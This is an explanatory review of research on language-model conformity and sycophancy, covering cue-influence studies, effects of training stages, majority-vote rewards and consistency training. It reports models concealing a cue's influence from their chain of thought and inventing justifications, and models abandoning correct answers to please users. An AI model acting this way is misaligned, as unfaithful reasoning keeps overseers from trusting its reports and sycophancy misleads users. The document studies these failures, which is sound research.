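Nobody can directly observe why a model gave an answer, but a change of answer can reveal an influence missing from its chain of thought. When adding a cue to a neutral prompt changes the model's answer to the option the cue names, researchers check whether the chain of thought describes the cue's influence.

*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, January 2025) used this method on MMLU questions, with a cue saying that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right. When the cue changed an answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Two other early reasoning models did so 47% and 68% of the time, and no model without reasoning training exceeded 13%. All the models wrote out their steps before answering, so the gap can't be due to some of them lacking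 room to explain.

On a question about which culture people used to call the temple-mound builders, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly chose the Mississippian culture without a cue, but chose the Hohokam when the professor did. Chua and Evans contrast two possible explanations for the Hohokam answer. One acknowledges that Mississippian seems to fit best but defers to the professor's choice. The other states that the Hohokam are associated with temple mounds and never mentions the professor. A reader of the second explanation would see a factual mistake and have no reason to suspect that the professor's choice had influenced the answer.

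A chain of thought counted as an admission only if it indicated that the cue had affected the answer. Repeating what the professor thought was not enough. Another language model classified the chains of thought, so the rates depend on how well it identified admissions.

The method also counts some changes that the cue didn't cause. Chua and Evans found that models changed about 1 to 5% of their answers for other reasons, while the cues usually changed 10 to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. Suppose 10% of answers switch to the named option with the cue, and 2% would have switched to it anyway. The cue then caused only four fifths of the switches, so a model that admitted the cue's influence every time would score only 80%.

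How often models disclosed a cue's influence depended heavily on the kind of cue. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it 34% of the time when the cue was a long argument for the wrong option, and 25% of the time when the cue was a black square that had marked the correct answers in earlier examples. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", all the models almost never disclosed the influence. Because the rates varied this much and none of these cues closely resembles a majority, the 59% is a poor guide to how often a model would disclose that it had followed one.

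Later tests of reasoning models have not been much more reassuring. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had driven their answers, disclosing some hints as little as 25% of the time. It also describes a companion study of 12 open-weight reasoning models, which found that models acknowledged hints at different rates in their thinking and in the answer the user sees. That study searched for keywords, which is a rough method because "professor" may appear in a sentence that rejects the professor's opinion, and an admission may use none of the expected words.

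Telling a model to reason before answering can reduce a majority's influence, but it can also make the remaining cases harder to spot than in answer-only replies, because the model may invent reasons for its answer.

### How longer reasoning and more conformity can go together

Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved the overall rate of conformity but left the ranking of tasks by conformity much the same. Even with reasoning, each model conformed more on the tasks it was likely to find harder. The average rank correlation between conformity and likely difficulty was 0.52 with reasoning and 0.48 in answer-only mode. One might expect the opposite pattern if models reason more about hard questions and reasoning reduces conformity.

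A small calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose each question has two options, the model's own answer is correct, and the group's agreement on the other option multiplies the odds of that option by four. The model answers with whichever option it considers more likely.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning | 100 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
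| Confidence in own answer, no group, answering at once | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence in own answer, no group, after reasoning | 99% | 75% |
| Probability of the group's answer, answering at once | 31% | 73% |
| Probability of the group's answer, after reasoning | 4% | 57% |

On the hard question, reasoning raises the odds of the model's own answer from 1.5:1 to 3:1. The group's evidence favors the other answer by 4:1, so the model still switches. It also writes twenty times as much as it does on the easy question. Across many such questions, long chains of thought would be associated with high conformity, even though reasoning reduces conformity on each question.

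In this account, a hard question causes both the long reasoning and the remaining uncertainty, and the uncertainty gives the group's answer more weight. The claim about uncertainty fits Hussain and Nielbo's results without reasoning, where conformity was higher in subjects with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.92 across the 57 MMLU subjects), although lucky guesses explain some of this. The claim about hard questions rests on the studies of reasoning length, which used other models and questions. Whether the same hard questions produce both long reasoning and conformity in the same model remains to be tested.

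### Telling deliberation from justification

A model might also take the group's answer at the start and then write a long defence of it. This would produce the same combination of length and conformity, and the defence might be longer for a hard question because there is more to explain. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* shows that models can keep writing after they have settled on an answer. The researchers trained *probes*, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. Stopping the reasoning once a probe could predict the answer cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. How often models kept writing after settling on an answer depended on the task's difficulty.

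To separate the two explanations, researchers could record how the probability of the group's answer changes as the model reasons. They could stop the model after a tenth of its reasoning, ask for an answer, and repeat this at later points, with and without the majority cue. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken et al., 2026) examines how accuracy and commitment to an answer develop during reasoning, though not specifically under a majority cue.

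An early preference for the group's answer would not prove that a model is justifying that answer rather than deliberating, because a model that has not yet worked anything out has little else to go on. The test is whether later steps can still change its answer. If the model derives a result that contradicts the group, a deliberating model should move away from the group's answer, while a justifying model will ignore the result or alter it to fit.

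Swapping chains of thought between prompts would be a stronger test. Researchers could take reasoning that the model wrote for the neutral prompt, which ends in the correct answer, and insert it after the prompt that states the majority's answer. If the model still gives the majority's answer, the cue is overriding the reasoning.

Researchers could also take reasoning written under the majority cue, delete every sentence that mentions the group, and insert the rest after the neutral prompt. If the reasoning presented the evidence accurately and only the mention of the group changed the answer, the model should now return to its original answer. If the reasoning contained invented facts that supported the group, those facts would remain and probably lead the model to the same wrong answer.

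Internal measurements might show whether a model keeps its original view after giving in to a majority. *Silent Dissent* (2026) measured how strongly models that had given in still represented their original premise, compared with agents whose peers had agreed with them. The share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model. The representation was 1.35 times as strong as in the comparison agents for the Qwen model and 0.06 times as strong for the Llama model.

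In both the Llama model and Qwen3.6-27B, mentioning an alternative without changing the answer weakened the trace about as much as giving in did. The weak trace therefore does not show that the Llama model had been persuaded. For this reason, tests of internal activity also need the control prompt that names the group's answer without a source.

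## What instruction and preference training change

Developers train a chat model in stages, and each stage could make it more or less likely to follow a majority. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Preference training then makes it more likely to produce responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. Some developers add a stage that rewards answers a program can check. Researchers often call everything after pretraining *instruction tuning*.

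### What next-word prediction rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If 80% of the texts that name Turkey's capital said Ankara and 20% said Istanbul, a model that predicted these texts perfectly would give Istanbul a probability of 20%. If most of the texts said Istanbul, the model's most likely answer would be wrong.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, using questions that many people answer wrongly. At the time, larger models generally repeated more of these falsehoods. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with tuned versions of the same models. Tuning changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 17 percentage points, but by only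 a few points on three other benchmarks.

How often a word appears in text doesn't fully explain why models give common answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", with no cue about other answers. The models said "oak" 95% of the time, while in an earlier survey of US students, 31% named it first. Averaged over 20 categories, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Across all the prompts, the models' most common answer averaged 63%, but it would have averaged 12% if they had picked words in proportion to their frequency in text.

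Supervised fine-tuning seems to produce much of this concentration. OLMo 3.1 32B is an open model whose developers publish a version after each training stage. Its base version gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer the question at all. The base model already ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. Fine-tuning apparently made the model more consistently give answers it already favoured.

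### Base models and tuned models

When Zhu and colleagues showed their four small models a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer, the instruction-tuned version of each model conformed less than its base version. The difference was large for Gemma-2 and Llama-3 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions already conformed little.

Tuning also lowered Llama-3-8B's measured rate of agreement with users' wrong answers to trivia questions, from 63.2% to 25.2%. However, this rate and the rate of correct answers add up to 100% for each version, so the test seems to have counted every error as agreement. The base version may have scored worse partly because it could answer fewer of the questions correctly.

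*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other cues, including a user's suggestion and misleading worked examples, and found the opposite. In four of five model families, the base model lost only 0.2 to 4% as many correct answers as the tuned model did. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, it lost about one and a half times as many.

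These percentages compare numbers of changed answers, not shares of the questions each model knew. Base models received the same prompts as tuned ones, and a base model that answered few of them correctly had few correct answers to lose. None of the seven cues was a majority cue, so the results don't directly contradict those of Zhu and colleagues.

### Firmness and influence

A model can also change fewer answers because it holds them more firmly, even if a cue influences it just as much. Yao and colleagues separated the two by measuring a model's *lead* and a cue's *push*:

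lead = ln(probability of the model's answer / probability of the named option)

push = lead without the cue − lead with the cue

The answer can switch to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a question has two options. A base model starts with a lead of 1, which gives its answer a probability of 73%, and a cue with a push of 1.5 reduces this to 38%. The tuned version starts with a lead of 4, or 98%, and the same cue has a push of 2, which reduces this to 88%. The push is larger in the tuned model, but only the base model changes its answer.

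In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, tuning made the top answer's typical lead over the second-best option about two to twenty times larger, depending on the model and dataset. Because of this larger lead, tuned models changed fewer answers than base models when a user's opinion preceded the question, even though the opinion shifted their preferences at least as much. The larger lead may also explain why Zhu and colleagues found less conformity after tuning. Its drawback is that it makes wrong answers harder to correct.

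Base models already gave more weight to some sources than others. For example, a professor's claim influenced them more than the same claim from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each model family and dataset, and the direction was the same before and after tuning in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. Much of the influence of a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining. The same is probably true of a stated majority, although the main comparisons did not include one.

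In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open-weight models on several cues, including a majority cue. They found that tuning mainly makes models favour the truth more strongly before any cue appears. It usually made large models harder to mislead, but it could make small ones easier to mislead. These findings are based on either the cue that misled each model most or several cues together, so they don't show how tuning changes the influence of a majority in particular.

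### Giving way in conversation

Tuning had a different effect when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues had the user reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released tuned models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6 to 52% of those they held most firmly.

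Naming an alternative answer had an even larger effect. Tuned models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12 to 52% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly when the sentence came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Most of them changed high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones, whereas a model that treated the objection as evidence would change low-confidence answers much more often.

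When a prompt cites a majority, the model hasn't yet answered. A group that disagrees with an answer the model has already given may therefore have a larger effect, as a user's objection does.

### The same model after each stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models from pretraining to release, using three benchmarks of agreement with a user. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a maths or medical question after the user objects. The second measures how often it picks the user's stated opinion from two positions, so 50% would be neutral. The third measures how often its advice flatters users or accepts their view of a situation.

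| Agreement with the user (%) | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given up, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Correct answers given up, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Correct answers given up, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
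| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the agreement on opinions and in advice was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

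The base scores are the hardest to interpret, because base models produced more malformed replies. The high rates in the first three rows also contrast with Yao and colleagues' base models, which held firm, but here the user went on to argue and cite sources. The columns can also hide changes within a stage. After an intermediate training stage that followed pretraining, SmolLM3 gave up 24.5% of its correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning then more than doubled this rate, although the table shows a fall from the base model.

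Preference training may also have had an indirect influence, because much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through it. A small model that imitates their responses could learn a tendency to agree before its own preference training begins.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OLMo 3 7B model and found a much larger effect. The test used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, followed by 11 kinds of user objection. OLMo gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly between the same two stages.

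The high starting level in Yang and colleagues' test doesn't explain the disagreement about OLMo, because the results also differ when measured in odds. Blank and colleagues found that the odds increased by a factor of 3.5, while Yang and colleagues found a factor of only 1.15. Differences in the questions and objections are a more likely reason. A user who cites sources may persuade the model at either stage, while a bare "That's wrong!" may work mainly on a model that has learned to give way.

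### How preference training changes the odds

Preference training usually starts from a fine-tuned model, called the *reference policy*. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to give each response a score that predicts these choices. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines how often raters should prefer the first response:

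probability that raters prefer response 1 = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))]

A difference of 0.5 means that raters prefer the first response 62% of the time.

The developers next train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard solution to this problem, in which the probability of a response y to a prompt is:

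π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy, r(y) is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference policy, while a small β lets the reward change it more. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the inverse of this quantity.) When comparing two responses, Z cancels:

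new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose the prompt says that most people chose B, and the reference policy gives B a probability of 25% and the correct answer 75%, so B's odds are 1 to 3. If B's reward is 0.5 higher and β is 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, to about 2.5 to 1. B's probability is then 71%, so a mild preference among raters has made B the more likely answer. With β = 1, the odds would rise only to 0.55 to 1, a probability of 35%.

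The same reward has little effect on an answer to which the model gives a very low probability. If B starts at 0.1%, the factor of 7.4 raises it only to about 0.7%. If the reward favours the majority's answer, preference training should therefore increase conformity most on questions where the reference policy gives competing answers similar probabilities. If raters reward correct answers instead, the same formula implies that training reduces conformity.

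Real training only approximates the formula. The formula also applies to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which OLMo and Tülu used. DPO trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It treats β × ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] as the reward, which is the formula rearranged, apart from a constant.

### What raters and reward models favour

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest this may be because raters find agreement more supportive or share the user's misconception. Raters who share a misconception could also reward it when the prompt mentions no opinion, and many raters are likely to share the popular ones.

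Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models directly. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief, and had a language model write 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing responses did on roughly 30 to 40%. On those prompts, training with the reward models would teach a model to repeat the user's mistake.

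To test whether the rewards predict behaviour, the researchers generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement increased on prompts where agreeing responses tended to get higher rewards and decreased on the others. This supports the mechanism in the formula, though choosing among finished responses doesn't change the model. In a separate comparison, a model that had gone through preference training agreed with users who were wrong more often than its fine-tuned predecessor did.

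Preference data can increase a model's agreement with users even if no response in the data gives way to a user's objection. In half of OLMo's preference data, the chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In Blank and colleagues' test, the larger model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Yet only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the model never wrongly gave in.

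Training on this half alone produced a model that gave up 35% of its correct answers. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate was 0.6%. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so the student apparently learned a difference between its two teachers that was not visible in any single pair of responses. But the teachers also differed in general ability. Across the 15 teacher pairs that Blank and colleagues tried, the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well, but larger models were often more sycophantic, so the ratio partly reflects ability.

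### Agreeing with a user and agreeing with a majority

None of these studies trained a model to agree with users and then measured whether it followed majorities more often. The claim that preference training causes conformity by teaching models to please users is therefore a hypothesis.

Models follow majorities and users to different degrees. De Marez and colleagues attributed a wrong answer to different sources, using two-option questions on which each model had favoured the correct answer. Averaged over all 56 models, the models switched to the wrong answer in 21% of cases when it came from a majority, 17% when it came from a very unsure user, 47% from a very sure user, 55% from an expert, and 46% from a single random person. A model that had learned only to please users would have no obvious reason to follow a random person so often.

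Related cues can also work in different ways inside a model. Gupta and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguished answers a model gave up from answers it kept. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer by the model itself both point to a particular option, but the two cues had different patterns, which were partly opposed in Llama. The overlap between patterns for different cues varied across models. Learning to follow one cue may therefore lead some models, but not others, to follow a second cue.

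However, Blank and colleagues' results show that a model can learn to defer to users from data with no examples of deference, so it could conceivably learn to follow majorities in the same way. Researchers could test this with the study's two versions of OLMo, trained with the original and the swapped preference pairs. They could add "Most people chose B" to questions that both versions answer correctly without it, then measure how far each version shifts towards B as well as how many answers change. If the majority cue, compared with a bare mention of B, has a larger effect on the version that defers to users, the training has probably affected both behaviours.

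### Where the comparison with people fails

People can learn to conform because others approve of agreement, which leads to normative influence, and because copying often works, which leads to informational influence.

Preference training resembles learning through approval, but the approval comes from raters. Someone who disagrees with classmates risks their disapproval, whereas a rater is usually not one of the people who "chose B" and has no reason to resent a model for contradicting that group. The same rater may reward agreeing with the user and also reward correcting the majority. After training, a model doesn't normally learn from the reactions of the people it talks to.

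Pretraining resembles learning by copying, but without feedback on whether the copying worked. Someone who follows a crowd into a restaurant soon learns whether the food is good, whereas a model gets the same reward for correctly predicting text that states a popular falsehood as for text that states a popular truth.

Training with rewards for answers that a program can check is closer to learning from success. But if the prompts don't include anyone else's answers, these rewards can't teach a model when to copy. They don't guarantee independence either. In Yang and colleagues' test of opinions, OLMo's agreement with users rose most, by 11.7 percentage points, during the stage that used such rewards.

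## Training on majority votes and training to withstand them

Developers can train a model on majority votes by rewarding it for giving its own most common answer. They can also do the opposite and train it to keep a correct answer when others disagree.

### Rewarding the most common answer

A *majority-vote reward* goes to every answer that matches the most common one among the model's own samples, so developers can train on questions without knowing the answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used it for test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same questions that will test it. For each question, the method works as follows:

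1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and counts the answers.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct.
4. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
5. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
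6. The updated model writes new responses, so the label can change from one round to the next.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers four of the models gave before and after training. All four are much weaker than today's best models. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain maths problems, and GPQA contains hard science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
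| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the result came close to that of training with the true answers.

Some of the gains may come from completing and formatting answers properly rather than from better mathematics. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% of the medium ones, and its responses to the easiest were the longest. It probably often failed to finish, or to state its answer in a form the program could read. Training raised its accuracy by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest, and made its responses much shorter.

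### Two questions with opposite results

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On question 1, six answers are correct. On question 2, three are correct, five give the same wrong answer, and the other two give different wrong answers.

The average reward on question 1 is 0.6, so the correct answers score 0.4 above average and the others 0.6 below. On question 2, the popular wrong answer scores 0.5 above average, while the correct answer and the two rarer errors each score 0.5 below. Training therefore pushes the model toward the right answer on question 1 and the wrong answer on question 2.

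The next table assumes that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, as the preference-training formula would with a suitable β.

| | Question 1, correct answer | Question 2, popular wrong answer | Question 2, correct answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| After one round | 75% | 67% | 20% | 47.5% |
| After two rounds | 86% | 80% | 12% | 49% |
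| After three rounds | 92% | 89% | 7% | 49.5% |

Average accuracy rises even though the model loses the correct answer to question 2, so a rising benchmark score can hide such losses. If training on one question had no effect on others, accuracy in this example could never exceed 50%, because the initial majority was right on only one of the two questions. But Zuo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished training more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes on a set of competition problems. Training on some questions must have changed the model's answers to others, which can turn a wrong majority into a right one.

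They also explain how training can succeed even when many labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The untrained model's errors varied so much that its most common answer made up just 16.6% of its answers. Most wrong answers therefore didn't match the wrong labels either, and correctly received no reward.

On question 2, only two of the ten rewards are correct. The method is safest when errors are scattered and most harmful when many samples share a misconception, such as that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey.

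### How a wrong majority takes over

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. The proof treats each question separately, so it leaves out benefits that can carry over from other questions.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found early gains comparable to those from training on true labels. With further training, the models began to optimise for agreement with themselves instead of correctness, which could eventually make their performance collapse. The study suggests stopping early or ordering the questions by difficulty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse.

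The reward can only favour answers that appear among the samples, so it can't restore a correct answer that has disappeared from them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tracks the size of each majority and how often the leading answer changes. When these changes become rarer, the model is about to settle on one answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training as a race between the leading answers and predicts beforehand which questions are still undecided.

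Some remedies use the same votes differently. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards only answers with strong support and also marks some answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on all the votes, not just the winner. On question 2, requiring 60% support would prevent training from rewarding the error. A reward equal to each answer's share of the votes would give the correct answer 0.3 instead of 0, but the popular error would still get 0.5. Neither change would help if 80% of the samples shared the error.

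Information from outside the model can help even then. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tool checks the sampled solutions before they count as votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains the true answers to selected questions. This substantially reduced collapse when an "oracle" chose the questions, which tended to have wrong majority answers.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* finds that training on wrong majority votes can still improve reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in how training combines many questions in one update. Errors in the rewards can partly cancel out if they push the model in different directions, but they add up if they have something in common.

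### Whether the reward increases deference to others

A majority-vote reward trains a model to agree with its own most common answer, and the training prompts need not mention other people's answers. This training might reduce conformity, because it increases the lead of the model's preferred answer and a larger lead is harder to overturn. It could instead teach the model to follow consensus cues if the training prompts contain them. When "Most people chose B" makes B the most common answer among the samples, the model is rewarded for answering B.

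No published experiment seems to have tested this. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) say in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that, to their knowledge, researchers have used majority-vote rewards to improve reasoning but not to reduce sycophancy. They came closest to testing it themselves when they trained small models on true-or-false questions that came with a user's opinion, and calculated the rewards from 64 responses to the same prompt.

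Their main reward, the Bayesian Truth Serum, favours answers that are more common than the responses predicted. Suppose 60% of the responses agree with the user, but every response predicted that 75% would. The part of the reward that depends on the answer is ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22 for agreeing and ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47 for disagreeing. A majority-vote reward would instead give 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing.

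The user's opinion changed SmolLM3-3B's answer on 23% of questions before training and on 4% afterwards. A second reward that is higher for rarer answers had a similar effect. Two versions of a third reward, which is given for matching another response regardless of how common the answer is, brought no reliable improvement. With one of them, the rate rose by 11 points.

This suggests that rewarding agreement among samples doesn't protect a model from an opinion in the prompt. The evidence is weak because Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The third reward was also noisier than the main one, which could explain its failure. On three of the four other models, the main reward hardly changed how often the user's opinion altered an answer.

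A direct test would be to train one copy of a model with majority-vote rewards and another with true labels, using the same questions without cues. Researchers could then add "Most people chose B" to new questions and measure how far each copy's probabilities shift towards B. Training a third copy with majority-vote rewards on prompts that include the cue would show whether the reward can teach deference.

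### Rewards for being right among peers

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) included other participants' answers in the training prompts but rewarded only correct answers. In its benchmark, KAIROS, a model takes part in a quiz with three to six simulated peers. The prompt first shows four earlier rounds, in which the peers agreed with the model between 0 and 100% of the time. It then gives a new question along with the peers' answers.

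The researchers first record the model's answer to the new question without any peers. Each peer then gives one of three answers, chosen at random: the model's own answer, a tempting wrong alternative, or a third answer. The third answer is the correct one if the model was wrong, and the least plausible wrong one if the model was right.

Five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were trained on 10,000 questions and tested on 3,000 from other sources. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated correct answers. In reinforcement learning, they reasoned first and got a reward if the final answer was correct. An additional reward for an internal debate between several "voices" brought no improvement.

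The table gives simple averages of the published results across the five models and four kinds of question.

| Further training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | 45.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with peers | 65.6% | 60.8% |

Peers lowered accuracy by just under five points both without further training and after reinforcement learning. These averages don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that reinforcement learning made models less robust to social influence.

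Including peers in the training prompts reduced the accuracy the model lost when peers were present. On BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen2.5-14B answered 86.5% of questions correctly alone, whether or not its reinforcement learning had included peers. With peers present, it scored 82.3% if its training had included them and 73.1% if it had not.

The models remained at least as willing to accept corrections as before. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of errors they corrected by about 7 points but reduced the share of correct answers they kept by about 16. Reinforcement learning brought the share of correct answers kept back to within a point of its original level and preserved the improvement in corrections.

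This improvement doesn't show that the models learned to judge their peers, because in KAIROS a peer's past agreement with the model has no bearing on whether the peer is right this time. About a third of the peers are right, whatever the model answered alone. A model therefore does best by solving the question itself, and it can't learn from the reward whom to trust. Reasoning may also explain much of the improvement, since the ordinary prompt asked for only an answer. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to tell reliable peers from unreliable ones, which requires a track record that predicts who is right.

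### Training a model to ignore a cue

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. In one version, developers record the model's answer to a neutral prompt, add a cue such as "I believe the answer is B", and train the model to give the recorded answer. They don't need to know the correct answer. Another version trains the model to keep its internal activity, rather than its answer, the same with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that both versions reduced sycophancy equally well in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

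But a majority is relevant if its members know something about the question. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether this training also reduces the influence of correct cues. They applied four versions of it to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,213 questions with a user's suggestion. Then, on questions the models got wrong without a suggestion, they suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

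The models were right to learn to ignore the suggestion, because it was correct on about 20% of the training questions, no better than a random guess. Even when the suggestion was correct, Gemma's recorded answer often was not, and training then taught the model to reject the correct suggestion. Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that took the suggestion's correctness into account, but this mostly made the models less resistant to wrong suggestions. A bare suggestion looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so the models had little basis for telling them apart.

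The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. The protection was usually much weaker when the suggestion came after the answer options. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods prevented less than a tenth of the errors. This matters for consensus cues because conformity experiments often list the other participants' answers after the question.

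Consistency training can also make a model more sycophantic if it already tends to defer. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. In models deliberately made sycophantic for the study, each method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Africa and Mani argue that training a model to agree with itself suppresses unstable habits but can strengthen stable ones.

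*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) uses dialogues to train models both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion. Only this balanced training consistently improved both behaviours, while training for one alone made models worse at the other. Dialogues may work better than bare suggestions because they can contain arguments for the model to judge.

### What prompt remedies cost

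Changing the prompt is cheaper than training, but it also makes models less open to correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such remedies:

- The *devil's advocate* adds a participant who gives a different wrong answer from the rest.
- *Question distillation* condenses the exchange to its question.
- The *empowered persona* tells the model to be confident and independent.
- *Anchored reconsideration* tells the model to change its answer only for a reason it can name.
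- *Reflection* asks the model to reflect on its choice.

In the table, "errors avoided" is the gain in resistance (correct answers kept when all peers are wrong), and "corrections lost" is the drop in receptivity (errors corrected when all peers are right). Both are in percentage points, averaged over the 23 models on MMLU.

| Remedy | Errors avoided | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | 1.5 | 3.7 |
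| Question distillation | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Empowered persona | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Anchored reconsideration | 4.9 | 10.7 |
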